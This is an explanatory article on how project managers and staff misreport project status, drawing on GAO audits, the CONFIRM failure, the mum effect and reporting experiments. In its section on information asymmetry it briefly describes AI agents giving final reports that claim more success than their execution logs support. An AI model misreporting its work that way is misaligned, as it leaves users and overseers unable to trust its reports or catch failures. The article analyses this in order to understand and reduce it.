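# Misreporting of project status by employees and contractors, and which remedies carry over to AI agents

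## What a status report is and how it can mislead

A status report describes to someone with authority over a project how its schedule, cost, scope and quality compare with the plan. It can be a monthly form, a slide in a meeting or a few spoken sentences. Executives and clients use these reports to decide whether to keep paying for the work, change it or stop it, and for much of a project's life they have little other information. The reports usually come from the people who do or manage the work, and they often describe it as going better than it is.

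Most of the research on misreporting concerns information technology. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) cites a McKinsey and Oxford study which found that large IT projects typically run 45 percent over budget and deliver 56 percent less value than predicted. Overruns of that size have many causes, but poor reporting can prolong them, because senior managers who do not know that a project is failing keep putting money into it. Management researchers call this pattern escalation of commitment. Nobody knows exactly how often people misreport project status.

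### Who reports to whom, and what

Suppose a hospital hires a software company to build an appointment-booking system by 1 June. Programmers and testers tell the company's project manager how their parts of the work are going. She combines their accounts into a report for the project's sponsor, the hospital executive who secured the budget and answers for the result. As the client, the hospital is the principal, which means that the company does the work for the hospital and the hospital relies on the report. Each link in this chain has a reporter and a recipient, and the project manager is both in turn. The chain looks much the same when an organization builds a system with its own staff, except that there is no contract.

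Status reports on public projects often go to another recipient as well. In the US state that Keil and colleagues studied, an oversight board assessed each major IT project every month, and agency heads had to answer its questions. The state controller could not release money to a large project without the board's certification, so a bad report could lead to a project losing its funding.

The reporter mostly compares actual spending with the budget and actual progress with milestones set at the start, and also says which functions work and how well. For the hospital, the reporter might write that the link to the patient records, planned for 1 March, will be ready on 20 March. Spending is fairly easy to check, but progress on half-written software is much harder to judge, even for an honest expert. Keil and colleagues stress how much such assessments depend on subjective judgment.

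### Red, yellow and green

Many organizations compress all this into one colour. The state's oversight board used green for "routine", yellow for "needs agency attention" and red for needing the board's own attention, so the colour showed who had to act. British government projects use a similar scale, with amber in the middle, but the colour is a forecast. According to Civil Service World, green from NISTA, the government's authority for infrastructure and major projects, means that delivery to time, cost and quality appears highly likely and no major outstanding issue seems to threaten it. Amber means that success is feasible but significant issues need management attention, and red means that the project is unachievable without re-scoping or reassessment. Readers need to know which kind of scale a report uses, because a project can need nobody's attention this month and still be unlikely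 to finish on time.

Who picks the colour also matters. In its annual report for 2025–26, NISTA listed 189 major projects, of which 29 were green, 109 amber, 34 red and 17 exempt from rating, according to Entrepreneur UK's *Major Government Projects Show Strong Delivery Foundations* (2026). NISTA calls the report an independent assessment, yet it also describes the position of the projects "as reported by departments". The senior responsible owner (roughly the sponsor) of the Lower Thames Crossing, a road scheme, set that project's green rating, according to a commentary quoted in Highways Magazine. The owner may well be right, but the rating is then the view of someone who answers for the project.

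Chief information officers (CIOs) at US federal agencies publish risk ratings for their large IT investments, and these can differ widely from an auditor's ratings. GAO, the audit office of Congress, assessed 95 such investments at 15 agencies, all mainly in development in the 2015 budget year. The CIOs had rated 61 green, 22 yellow and 12 red. GAO rated only 15 green, 44 yellow and 36 red, according to MeriTalk. ExecutiveGov quotes a breakdown in which GAO saw more risk than the CIO in 60 cases, the same in 22 and less in 13.

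Several things other than dishonesty could help explain these 60 cases. Forty of the CIO ratings were out of date when the auditors looked, and seven agencies had rating processes that ignored active risks. The lean towards more risk also comes partly from the three-colour scale, since a second rater who disagrees with a green can only choose a riskier rating. And GAO was estimating risk too, with no finished projects to check against. Still, a sponsor who took the greens at face value would have worried about far fewer projects than the auditors did. MeriTalk notes that HealthCare.gov, the US health insurance website, had a healthy rating on the same public dashboard. After the site's troubled launch in October 2013, a White House spokesman said that nobody had anticipated the scale of the problems. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) opens its advice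 to managers with that remark.

### Omission, bias and honest mistakes

A rating can be wrong in several ways. Suppose the hospital project's link to the patient records fails a test in April. If the project manager reports the finished screens but not the failed test, she is *withholding*, which means leaving out a fact about the project that the recipient would want to know. Keil and colleagues use the word only for deliberate omissions. They distinguish it from misrepresentation, in which the reporter misstates the condition of the work or the size and causes of its problems.

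*Optimistic biasing* means reporting a better state than the reporter believes to be true, as when she expects to finish six weeks late but reports a two-week delay. *Pessimistic biasing* means reporting a worse state than she believes to be true, as when she expects to finish on time but warns of a two-week delay, perhaps so that she will seem to have rescued the project.

A *status error* is a mistake about the true state of the work, made before any decision about what to report. She makes this error if her tester has tried the link only with recently admitted patients and she sincerely reports that it works for everyone. The sponsor cannot tell this report from a dishonest one by reading it. A report can also contain both an error and a bias, and researchers have modelled this combination in two stages.

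*Information asymmetry* makes it possible for a status report to mislead. The reporter knows something about the work that the recipient cannot easily find out. At a demonstration of a booking system, for example, the sponsor can click through the screens, but only the programmers know that the appointments shown come from a made-up list.

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and then reports the result to its user. The user is often in the sponsor's position, seeing only the final report and never opening the execution record, the log of what the agent did and saw. A report that shows more success than the record supports (upward deception) can therefore easily go unnoticed.

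### The CONFIRM reservation system

In 1988 Marriott, Hilton and Budget Rent-a-Car entered a joint venture with AMRIS, a computing subsidiary of American Airlines' parent company, AMR. They wanted one system, CONFIRM, that would let customers book flights, hotel rooms and rental cars together. AMR had already built SABRE, a very successful airline reservation system, and the partners hoped to repeat that success. The standard account of what followed is Effy Oz's 1994 article in *Communications of the ACM*. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, condensed it into a timeline for computer engineering students at MIT.

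Work on CONFIRM began in September 1988, with an estimated cost of $55 million and completion planned for June 1992. By February 1990 the project was three months behind. That spring, employees estimated that it would not be ready in time, and they were told to change their revised dates to match the original schedule. By October, after two years of work, the project was a year behind.

A new plan in February 1991 reflected part of this. It raised the cost to $92 million and postponed some of the features from June 1992 to March 1993. Employees were still under pressure to meet the dates, and that spring they were told to make their timetables fit the schedule or lose their jobs. In the summer a consultant reviewed the project. Management found the consultant's conclusion too negative, buried the report and fired the consultant.

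In April 1992, the partners learned how serious the problems were. CONFIRM failed tests at Hilton that month, and AMR told them the project needed another 15 to 18 months, though the original deadline was less than three months away. A second estimate put the project two years behind schedule. The partners cancelled it in July, after spending $125 million. Saltzer's timeline adds $160 million in lost opportunities.

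Senior managers said the true state of the project had surprised them. They blamed employees for not disclosing it in time, as Keil and colleagues recount, and the company eventually fired managers for the same failure. But in the spring of 1990, employees had disclosed it to someone at least one level above them, who then told them to change the dates.

It is less clear how much of the loss was due to false reporting. AMR blamed its partners and sued them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AMR Sues Network Partners* (1992), AMR claimed that the three had supplied only company-specific data, which made integration impossible. The partners countersued, and the parties later settled. Saltzer doubts that honest managers would have delivered the system on time. He points to a technical choice that forced the programmers to write in machine language, and thinks the concealment probably only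 delayed recognition of the disaster. If he is right, truthful reports in 1990 would not have produced a working CONFIRM, but they would have let the partners stop or rethink it two years earlier, when much of the $125 million was presumably still unspent.

### How the research developed

Psychologists first studied how people deliver bad news in simpler situations than a failing project. Several studies in the 1960s suggested that people soften it, but other explanations were hard to rule out. In one study, participants had to read an abusive evaluation aloud to its target, and they may have been worrying mainly about the impression they made. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes how Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tried in 1970 to find out whether people would soften news just because it was bad.

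Rosen and Tesser recruited people, supposedly to compare deodorants. During the task, each participant overheard a message that a man named Glenn Lester should call home immediately because there was very good news for him or, in the other condition, very bad news. Lester then walked in. Nine participants in the good-news condition gave him the full message as soon as he arrived, compared with two in the bad-news condition. Those with bad news were more likely to tell him to call home without saying whether the news was good or bad, and they took longer to do so. A questionnaire showed that both groups felt equally responsible for passing the message on and were confident that they had understood it, so confusion or indifference is unlikely to explain the gap. They called the reluctance the mum effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages".

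The counts are small, but the effect has appeared again under different conditions. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. Finders returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, though only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, Dibble (2017) asked students to imagine that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam result and that the friend wanted to know it. Among the 309 students whose answers he analysed, average reluctance to tell was 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. It made no difference whether the friend asked in person, by text message or by email. The students only imagined the conversation, so they might have acted differently in a real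 one.

For recipients of status reports, the 1970 experiment may be most useful because Rosen and Tesser excluded pressures that employees often face. Lester had no authority over the participants, who had not caused his news and had no obvious reward or punishment to expect for delivering it. A project manager who must report a delay is describing her own work to someone who controls her budget and perhaps her next job. She would probably be more reluctant to give bad news than a stranger in a deodorant study, although her duty to report would counteract some of that reluctance.

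In the 1970s, organizational researchers began studying how subordinates distort the information they send to their bosses. Keil and colleagues draw on two of these researchers, Athanassiades (1973) and O'Reilly (1974, with Roberts, and 1978), for their definitions of withholding and misrepresentation. In 1986, Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani gave questionnaires to more than 300 clerical and managerial employees at eight ranks of a large public utility. Besides withholding, they looked at gatekeeping (passing on only some of the information received), summarizing that emphasizes some parts and shortens others, and changing the content outright. Fulk and Mani promised anonymity, but because the employees were describing their own conduct, they may have admitted to less than they did.

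Studies of software projects began in the late 1990s. Mark Keil and Daniel Robey interviewed IT auditors and found that even they, whose job is to find trouble, sometimes hesitated to report it. In laboratory experiments from 2001 onward, participants read about a troubled project and said whether they would report the bad news. Large surveys came later. One, by Thompson, Smith and Iacovou in 2007, linked better reporting to better project outcomes. This could mean that misreporting does damage, but it is also easier to report honestly on a project that is going well.

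By 2014, Keil and colleagues had counted about fifteen studies of misreporting on IT projects. None had followed the process on live projects under audit, so they conducted 118 interviews, mostly with people on nine such projects in one state government. The oversight board rated eight of the nine green when the research began. Teams on some of the nine had nonetheless turned to defensive reporting.

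## How error and bias combine in a report

A project manager may report green on a troubled project because she has not noticed the trouble, or because she has noticed it and decided to report green anyway. Snow and Keil (2002), in *The challenge of accurate software project status reporting*, combined these possibilities in a two-stage model. First the manager judges the state of the work, and her judgment may contain a status error. Then she decides whether to report the status she believes or a better or worse one, and the recipient sees only what she reports.

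Suppose the hospital's booking system is going to be ten weeks late. The project manager thinks it will be six weeks late, because nobody has yet tried the system with a full day's appointments, and she reports two because she hopes to catch up. Her report is eight weeks too low, four from error and four from bias. If the sponsor persuaded her to be completely candid, she would still say six weeks. Error and bias can also cancel out. If the true delay had been two weeks, the same report would have been correct, even though she believed it was false.

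*A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) describes a similar model, in which managers slant their reports only upwards. It calls the combined effect of error and bias "distortion". The reported state can differ greatly from the true one, and the gap depends heavily on how much bias the manager applies.

### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers. An organization has 100 projects, and 40 of them are in trouble. Managers judge each project correctly 80 percent of the time, so they recognize 32 of the 40 troubled projects and miss 8. They also wrongly judge 12 of the 60 healthy projects to be in trouble. If they all reported what they believed, the sponsor would receive 56 green reports and 44 red ones, and 8 of the 56 greens (14 percent) would be false.

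Now suppose that managers report as green half of the projects they judge to be in trouble. This turns 22 of the 44 reds green. Of those 22 projects, 16 are actually in trouble. The other 6 are healthy projects that their managers had misjudged, so their green reports are accurate by accident. The sponsor now receives 78 greens, of which 24 (31 percent) are false.

Many reports also pass through a second manager on the way up. If she changes half of the remaining 22 red reports to green, only 11 reach the top as red, and 8 of those are for projects that are really in trouble. The other 32 troubled projects are reported as green.

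| | Green reports | Troubled projects reported green | Troubled projects reported red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers report what they believe | 56 | 8 (14% of greens) | 32 |
| Managers turn half of their reds green | 78 | 24 (31%) | 16 |
| A second manager turns half of the remaining reds green | 89 | 32 (36%) | 8 |

The last column comes from multiplying the rates at each step. The first manager recognizes 80 percent of the 40 troubled projects and reports half of those as red. The second manager passes on half of those reports, so 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20 percent of the troubled projects, or eight, reach the top as red. A third manager who also passed on half would reduce that to four.

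Software developers call this "green shifting." A columnist in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, heard the term from two people at a 2005 conference and used it for written reports that get greener, or more favorable, with each political filter they pass through. This is a practitioner's observation that nobody measured, but it fits the CONFIRM project, where superiors told employees to change their estimates.

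About 73 percent of the reds in the example are true whether the sponsor receives 44, 22 or 11 of them. A sponsor who receives 11 reds and checks only those projects would find three false alarms and might conclude that the managers worry slightly too much. The check would not reveal the 32 troubled projects reported as green.

Real managers would not soften reports at random, as the managers in this example do. If they softened mainly the mild cases, the sponsor would still see the worst projects reported as red. If they hid the most embarrassing cases, the sponsor would be worse off than the table shows. A second manager may also know that her staff are too optimistic and correct for it, in which case the extra layer of management would help.

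### Why error and bias need different remedies

Suppose the organization in the example trained its managers and improved its tests until every judgment was correct. The managers would recognize all 40 troubled projects but still report 20 of them as green, only slightly fewer than the original 24. If they instead kept their imperfect judgment but always reported what they believed, they would report only 8 troubled projects as green.

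Candour helps so much more than accuracy here because the example assumes a lot of bias. If managers softened their reports on only one in ten of the projects they judged to be in trouble, about 11 troubled projects would appear as green, 8 of them through honest mistakes. Perfect judgment would then cut the number to 4, while perfect candour would cut it only to 8. So before choosing a remedy, a recipient who has been misled should try to find out what the reporter knew at the time. If the project's files contain a failed test from before the report, that would suggest bias, or at least poor communication inside the team. If no one had run the test, error is more likely.

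Better tests, clearer criteria and fresher data reduce error. Many of the US federal ratings were out of date when GAO checked them, which shows how much room for improvement there can be. An earlier GAO review found that the Social Security Administration reset its cost and schedule baselines every year, which made overruns easier to miss. An official could follow such a procedure in good faith and still report the wrong colour. Following the recommendations in GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2016), several departments, including Agriculture and Energy, rewrote their scoring criteria to account for active risks.

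New criteria do little to stop a manager from keeping a risk off the list. To reduce bias, an organization has to change how it treats people who report bad news, or give them less freedom to choose what the recipient sees. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* links the reliability of reports to both the organization's culture and the manager's skill. Promising not to punish bad news does not help a manager who mistakenly believes that the work is on schedule. A few measures address both error and bias. For example, if the sponsor watches a test of the booking system with real patient records, the project manager learns whether it works and cannot hide the result.

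### How often managers bias their reports

*The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) contains the most quoted estimate, which is that managers bias about 60 percent of status reports on high-risk IT projects, and that the bias is optimistic twice as often as pessimistic. Out of 100 such reports, about 40 would make the project look better than the manager believes it is, 20 would make it look worse, and 40 would match the manager's opinion. A biased report can still have the right colour, since a manager can play down a delay without turning a red project green.

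The 60 percent estimate comes from a simulation model, not from comparing reports with the true state of projects. According to Keil and colleagues, in their study of the state government projects, the model was based on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers. The managers also answered an open-ended question about reasons for biasing. The estimate therefore depends on what these people said and on how the model combined it. Managers may have admitted to less bias than they practised. They may also have remembered the dramatic cases better than the many months in which they reported what they thought.

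Later summaries make the evidence sound stronger. In their advice to managers, also from 2014, Keil and colleagues say they "reviewed the records" of 56 managers and that project managers bias 60 percent of their reports. A reader would naturally assume that researchers had checked old status reports and marked the false ones. The advice also omits the restriction to high-risk projects and changes "twice as likely" to "more than twice as likely". Mark Keil was an author of the 2007 article and both later summaries, so the differences probably come from condensing the result for a magazine. Anyone who quotes the figure should describe it as an estimate for risky IT projects.

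Auditors look at actual ratings, but they find a mixture of error, bias and differences of opinion. MeriTalk's published totals for 95 federal investments, combined with details of the 13 that GAO considered less risky than the CIOs did, show how GAO rated the 61 that CIOs had rated green. GAO agreed on only 10 of them. It rated 28 yellow and 23 red, which put more than a third of the 61 in the worst category.

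The CIOs did not necessarily misreport the 51 investments. The Department of Defense considers its major investments "inherently high risk" and rates them relative to that baseline, so a green rating there means something different than at other agencies. Its investments account for 19 of the 60 cases in which GAO saw more risk. GAO also acknowledged that the CIOs could have known more than the auditors. But the auditors worked from the agencies' own lists of risks, so they may have missed problems that nobody had written down.

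The result of such a check also depends on the auditors' method. In 2013, GAO reviewed 80 ratings at eight agencies and found 53 consistent with the risk of the investment, 20 partly consistent and 7 inconsistent. About two thirds of the ratings therefore matched the auditors' assessment, compared with less than a quarter in 2016. The two reviews covered different investments, and "consistent with the risk" is probably an easier standard to meet than an exact match of colours. Neither result can be converted into a rate of dishonest reporting. The available evidence supports the view that misreporting is common on difficult IT projects, but it is not enough to give a precise percentage.

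### Why some managers report pessimistically

If Snow and colleagues are right, about one report in five on a high-risk project is gloomier than its author's real opinion. A manager who warns of trouble early may get more money or time, and Snow and colleagues describe the motive as wanting "to create slack for contingencies that may arise later".

Officials at the US Department of Homeland Security told GAO that program managers sometimes score a risk higher to bring it to management's attention. A bad rating can also reflect poor information. The Department of Commerce rated one program yellow partly because the people running it had not been open about their activities, and the department considered red. GAO rated the program green because its overall risk was low and it was close to its budget and schedule. Commerce was not necessarily biased, since it may have sincerely thought that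 the lack of information made the program risky.

Keil and colleagues also suggest that pessimists give the most accurate reports, because their pessimism tends to offset the errors they make in judging a project. In the worked example, however, pessimism makes the reports less accurate. If the managers report as red every project they judge to be in trouble and a quarter of the 56 they judge to be healthy, they catch 2 of the 8 troubled projects they had missed but add 12 false alarms. They then get 30 of the 100 colours wrong, compared with 20 when they report what they believe.

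Before any second manager intervenes, the optimistic managers in the example also report 30 projects wrongly, showing 24 troubled projects as green and 6 healthy projects as red. For the pessimists, these numbers are reversed. A sponsor would usually prefer the pessimists' mistakes, since an unnecessary inquiry tends to cost less than a failed project. But pessimism improves accuracy only if managers' honest mistakes are mostly missed problems. That seems plausible for software, where serious defects often stay hidden until late testing, though the example assumes equal error rates in both directions. Pessimism can also lead the sponsor to ignore real warnings, because the sponsor may stop believing a manager who always asks for more time than she needs.

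### Biased reports and project results

Most researchers have concluded that bias harms projects. Kaufmann's doctoral dissertation, *Supporting organizational adaptation through successful strategic and operational project portfolio management* (2022), recounts one example, a 2009 survey of project managers by Iacovou, Thompson and Smith. In that survey, optimistic biasing was associated with lower reporting quality, and better reporting was associated with better results. But a study in one of the dissertation's own chapters came to the opposite conclusion about optimism. It later appeared as a journal article, *The performance effects of optimistic and pessimistic project status reporting behavior* (Kaufmann and Kock, 2023).

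Kaufmann and Kock studied actual status reports rather than asking managers about their reporting. The reports came from the project database of a large international company that builds complex machinery to order. The database contained 46,474 monthly reports on 1,229 projects from 2006 to 2016. Each month the project managers gave senior managers a red, amber or green rating, together with figures such as the project's expected profit margin and the cost of its risks.

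The database did not contain the true state of each project, so Kaufmann and Kock compared each colour rating with the one a statistical model predicted as most likely. The model used the project's age, size and division and the previous month's margin, risk costs and contingency costs. They treated its prediction as what an average manager would have reported on the same data. They classed a report as optimistic if the actual manager chose a better colour and pessimistic if she chose a worse one. By this measure, 68 percent of the reports were neutral, 18 percent pessimistic and 14 percent optimistic.

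The measure compares managers only with each other, so these percentages do not show that pessimism is more common than optimism. If all the managers had reported every overspent project as green, the model would have predicted green for such projects, and all those reports would have counted as neutral. The percentages therefore do not contradict the estimate by Snow and colleagues, which concerned the gap between what managers believe and what they report.

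Kaufmann and Kock measured results by the company's forecast of each project's final profit margin, made three months after the report. They compared each project with itself over time, so that fixed features such as its division or original contract size could not explain the differences. They also controlled for its current margin, risk costs, predicted colour and percentage of completion. They expected lower margins after optimistic reports, because senior managers would learn of problems too late, and higher margins after pessimistic ones.

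They found the reverse. Three months after an optimistic report, the forecast margin was 3.01 points (presumably percentage points of profit margin) higher than after a neutral one, and after a pessimistic report it was 0.17 points lower. In a version of the analysis that let the link vary with progress, optimism went with a margin about 4.4 points higher at the start of a project and about 1.3 points higher at completion. Pessimism went with a margin about 1.9 points lower at the start, but the sign changed a little after the halfway point, and the margin was about 1.4 points higher by completion.

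The result for optimism was similar when Kaufmann and Kock looked six, nine or twelve months ahead, and completed projects with more optimistic reports had higher actual final margins. The result for pessimism is much weaker. The average difference was tiny, and it was not statistically significant when they left the predicted colour out of the analysis. When they accounted for a project's earlier reports, pessimism was associated with a higher margin on projects where it had been rare and a lower one where it had been frequent.

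Kaufmann suggests several explanations. A manager who reports green may avoid interference from senior managers who know less about the project, or may attract extra staff and money, which tend to go to promising projects. A red rating may bring so much scrutiny that people become afraid to make decisions. More capable managers may also be justifiably more confident.

This last explanation may account for more of the pattern than Kaufmann suggests. The model predicted each colour from only a few figures, while the manager knew far more about the project. If the figures point to red but she has just heard that the customer will pay for a costly change, she may report green. Kaufmann and Kock would class her report as optimistic, although she believes it and it is accurate. The margin then rises, as she expected. A manager who sees trouble before it shows in the figures would likewise count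 as pessimistic, and the margin would then fall as she expected. Some of the "bias" in the study could therefore be good judgment, which would produce the observed pattern even if no report helped or harmed a project.

Company records avoid a weakness of surveys, in which the same manager often describes both how she reported and how the project turned out, and a failure may change how she remembers her reports. Companies record the colour before the later margin, so nobody has to rely on memory. But neither method reveals why a manager chose a colour, and comparing a project with itself at different times cannot remove the influence of news that only she has heard. Kaufmann and Kock observed how managers chose to report. To find out whether optimistic reporting itself raises margins, researchers would have to change how some managers report, preferably choosing them at random, and compare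 their projects with the rest.

Even if optimism did raise margins, false green reports might not be good for the people who receive them. The margin was the company's profit on work for outside customers and does not show whether those customers were satisfied. Kaufmann also warns that the findings may not apply to internal projects, such as IT or research, which have no profit margin. And if a project did better because its green rating brought in extra staff, another project may have lost those staff. Kaufmann and Kock did not measure the effect on the company's projects as a whole.

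## Why employees hold back or soften bad news

For the 2007 study of biasing, Snow and colleagues asked project managers why they reported optimistically. *Effect of Senior Managers' Characteristics on Project Manager's Reporting Tendencies* (Jang and Oh, 2012) summarizes the answers. Some managers feared that a superior who heard bad news would send someone to watch the project. Some did not want to disappoint the person receiving the report or look bad themselves. Others believed they would eventually overcome the problem, so a green report may have seemed to them only slightly premature.

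People do not always know why they kept quiet, and a respectable reason is easier to give than an embarrassing one. Researchers have therefore also run experiments in which people read about an invented project with a problem, with one or two facts changed between versions. Many of these experiments use the same model of how an employee decides.

### From noticing a problem to reporting it

The model comes from research on whistle-blowing, in which members of an organization disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act. Dozier and Miceli introduced it in 1985, building on studies of why bystanders do or do not step in. *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007) describes the three steps that researchers borrowed for IT projects. An employee who knows about a problem first judges whether somebody ought to report it, and then whether she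 is personally responsible for doing so. The more responsible she feels, the more willing she should be to report.

Suppose a tester on the hospital's booking system finds that the link to the patient records sometimes drops a patient's allergies. She may not report it because she thinks it is an ordinary defect that the programmers will fix by Friday. If she thinks the sponsor should know, she may still assume that it is the project manager's job to tell the sponsor, while the project manager assumes that somebody else already has. Even if she accepts that reporting the defect is up to her, she may stay silent because the project manager shouted at the last person who brought one up.

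The sponsor hears nothing in any of these cases, but the remedies differ. A list of defects that employees must always report would help a tester who underestimates the problem. Making one named person responsible for reporting would help if everyone is waiting for someone else to do it. Neither would do much for a tester who is afraid of her manager.

Researchers have linked different pressures to different steps. They expect the size of the likely damage to affect whether an employee thinks somebody ought to report, and misconduct on the project to affect how responsible she feels for reporting. A shared belief at work that speaking up is useless or dangerous could affect all three steps, because an employee who expects no result may also stop seeing reporting as her duty.

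Progress on software is hard to measure, so an employee may not be sure there is anything to report. Jang and Oh cite a 1980 article by Zmud, who observed that a manager may see that her project is late without being sure how late. She may also suspect a problem she cannot confirm. Waiting for certainty can look like good professional practice, and sometimes it is. But a sponsor who wants early warnings has to accept that some will be wrong.

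The whistle-blowing model does not fit ordinary status reports perfectly. A late module may not involve any wrongdoing, so Park counts any potential problem as bad news. Reporting a delay is also part of a project manager's job, whereas a whistle-blower often acts against the wishes of the people in charge.

In the model, being "responsible" means having a duty to report, but an employee can also be responsible for causing the problem. Keil and colleagues describe a study in which employees were less likely to report a potential problem if they thought it was their own fault or that there was still time to correct it. (Some people also speak up more readily when they can blame a vendor.) The programmer who wrote the faulty link to the patient records may therefore have both the clearest duty to report it and the strongest reason not to. Keil, Smith and Sarkar point out in *The roles of mood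 and conscientiousness in reporting of self‐committed errors* that earlier studies had seldom looked at this situation. Participants in those studies typically had to report a problem that other people had caused, which is presumably easier.

### Experiments with the model

Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, tested the model in a role-playing experiment about a troubled project. They varied how much harm the project's failure would do if the participant did not report the bad news, and how much wrongdoing the participant had seen on the project. They asked about reporting to people inside and outside the organization, and found some differences between the two. According to Park, their model explained 24 percent of the variation in participants' willingness to report. The rest could come from factors such as personality, past experience of bosses,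 or careless answers.

In his first experiment, Park asked 155 business undergraduates to imagine being on a project team whose software had a serious bug. Their company had promised to have the software running at the client's site within a week. He randomly assigned the participants to one of four versions of the scenario. In two versions, the software controlled radiation treatment and the bug would give patients lethal doses. In the other two, it managed people's wealth and the bug would bankrupt them. Park also varied whether the bug would affect 99 percent of these people or one in a billion. He told all participants that they faced no personal liability.

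The participants rated their willingness to report on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). These are the averages:

| | Bug would kill patients | Bug would bankrupt clients |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent of people affected | 6.26 | 5.89 |
| One in a billion affected | 5.14 | 4.71 |

Raising the number of victims increased willingness by more than a point in both stories. Because Park assigned the versions at random, this is good evidence that the number of victims caused the increase. The kind of harm did not significantly change how serious participants thought the impact would be. They rated almost certain death for nearly every patient at 6.28 and almost certain bankruptcy for nearly every client at 6.10. People who had really found such a bug would probably see a bigger difference, so some participants may have been responding mainly to the percentages on the page.

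As expected, students who felt more strongly that somebody ought to report the bug also felt more personally responsible for reporting it (0.58, where 0 would mean no link), and those who felt more responsible were more willing to report it (0.57). Students who described themselves as more moral scored higher on all three measures. Students who were generally more willing to talk, for example in meetings or with strangers, were not significantly more willing to report the bug. If that is also true at work, a sponsor cannot assume that a talkative project manager is candid.

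Park's model explained 51 percent of the variation in willingness to report, but this does not show that people go through the steps in order. All three judgments came from one questionnaire. If perceived damage affected willingness only through the other two judgments, its correlation with each successive step should be weaker. The correlations that follow from Park's figures are about 0.48 with the judgment that somebody ought to report, 0.40 with felt responsibility, and 0.57 with willingness, which should have been the lowest of the three. Many participants may have decided that the bug was bad enough to report and then answered the other questions to match. The model may be more useful as a list of things that can stop a report than as an account of how people think.

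*The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated the 2001 experiment almost exactly. It confirmed that people who think somebody ought to report bad news feel more responsible for reporting it, though only when they would report it internally. But participants who felt more responsible were more reluctant to report to someone in the chain of command, whereas in the original experiment they were less reluctant. Two other links also failed to appear. Participants who saw more risk in the project were not necessarily more likely to think that somebody ought to report its status, and those who saw more wrongdoing did not feel significantly more responsible.

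Petter and colleagues suggest that corporate scandals and the laws that followed may have made people more sensitive to these questions. Alternatively, someone who takes the duty seriously may also think harder about how her boss will react, or may suspect that the boss is part of the problem and prefer to tell an auditor. The experiment did not test these explanations, and the reversal could also be due to chance.

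Park's experiment and one from 2004 agree with the original on this link, so most of the evidence still favours the view that responsibility makes people more willing to report. However, Mark Keil was an author of the two published experiments and supervised Park's dissertation. Other researchers repeated the experiment and got the opposite result for this central link, which makes it less certain than a count of studies would suggest. A sponsor should not rely on telling employees that reporting is their duty, since they may accept the duty and still avoid telling their boss.

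### Punishment and the chance of concealment

In 2004, Keil, Smith, Pawlowski and Jin published an experiment that added two situational factors to the model. One was organizational climate, meaning whether a person who reports bad news can expect reward or punishment. The other was information asymmetry, here meaning whether the participant could keep the news hidden. For example, the hospital's project manager could hide a fault in the booking screens only until the next demonstration, but a fault in how the system stores old appointments might stay hidden for a year. According to Park, the model with these additions explained 38 percent of the variation in willingness to report.

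*Will They Report It?* describes one of the experiment's four scenarios, which Sajeev and Crnković reused with their own participants. In it, the participant leads a software project and learns of a serious problem that will later cost the client a lot of money. Nobody else knows about the problem, and nobody will ever find out that the participant knew. The participant is about to move overseas for a new job with a promotion, so his career will not be affected whether or not he reports the problem. He says how likely he is to tell his supervisor. He is then asked whether he would go to the supervisor's supervisor if the supervisor did nothing, and to a senior executive if neither of them acted.

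The 2004 researchers averaged the answers to these three questions. Sajeev and Crnković, whose 37 participants were graduate students of software engineering in Sweden and Croatia, analyzed the answers separately and found a large difference between them. On a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 7 ("definitely not"), the average was 2 for telling the supervisor and 3.93, almost exactly "undecided", for going over the supervisor's head. Answers to the two questions about going higher were closely correlated with each other (0.86), but only loosely with the answer about telling the supervisor (0.5 and 0.33). Averaging all three therefore combines two rather different decisions.

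Employees on the CONFIRM project faced both decisions. Once a superior had told them to change their dates, they could get the truth to Marriott or Hilton only by going over that person's head or outside the company. The 37 students were undecided about going over a superior's head even in a scenario that protected their careers. Executives can therefore never hear the truth even when employees readily tell it to their own managers.

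The climate that matters may also differ between countries. In 2003, Tan and colleagues published matching experiments with 162 professionals in the United States and 192 in Singapore, all taking master's-level evening classes. They chose the US to represent individualistic cultures and Singapore to represent collectivistic ones. The likelihood of reward or punishment affected the Americans more than the Singaporeans, while the chance of keeping the news hidden had a stronger effect on the Singaporeans.

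If the difference is real, a promise not to punish bad news might help more in an American team, and a measure that makes concealment harder might help more in a Singaporean one. But comparing two countries gives only weak evidence about individualism, because the US and Singapore also differ in labour markets, laws and relations between bosses and staff. Sajeev and Crnković found no significant differences between students from Western Europe, Eastern Europe and Asia, but with only 37 people they could easily have missed one.

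*Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects* (2009) reports an experiment from Park's dissertation that studied how a bad climate arises. It draws on a theory by Morrison and Milliken, who argued in 2000 that many employees know about problems but do not dare to tell their superiors. In their view, this starts with managers who fear negative feedback and create structures and practices that block information on its way up. Employees then come to share the belief that speaking up is pointless or dangerous, which they called a climate of silence.

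Park wrote eight versions of a scenario, which varied the organization's structures and policies, its managers' practices, and the demographic similarity between top managers and employees. All three contributed to the climate of silence that participants perceived, and that climate made them less willing to report. The result supports the theory in one respect, since people who read about such an organization expect silence to be safer. But real climates of silence develop over years, and readers of a short scenario can only guess what working in one would be like.

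The averages in these role-play experiments probably overstate how often people would report bad news. Participants risk nothing, face no angry sponsor, and know that reporting is the respectable answer. The researchers kept the answers anonymous to reduce the temptation to look good, but people may also want to look good to themselves. Differences between versions of a scenario are more trustworthy, because participants in every version have the same temptation. If a larger number of victims raises willingness to report by a point among students who all exaggerate their courage, it may well affect employees too, though perhaps by a different amount.

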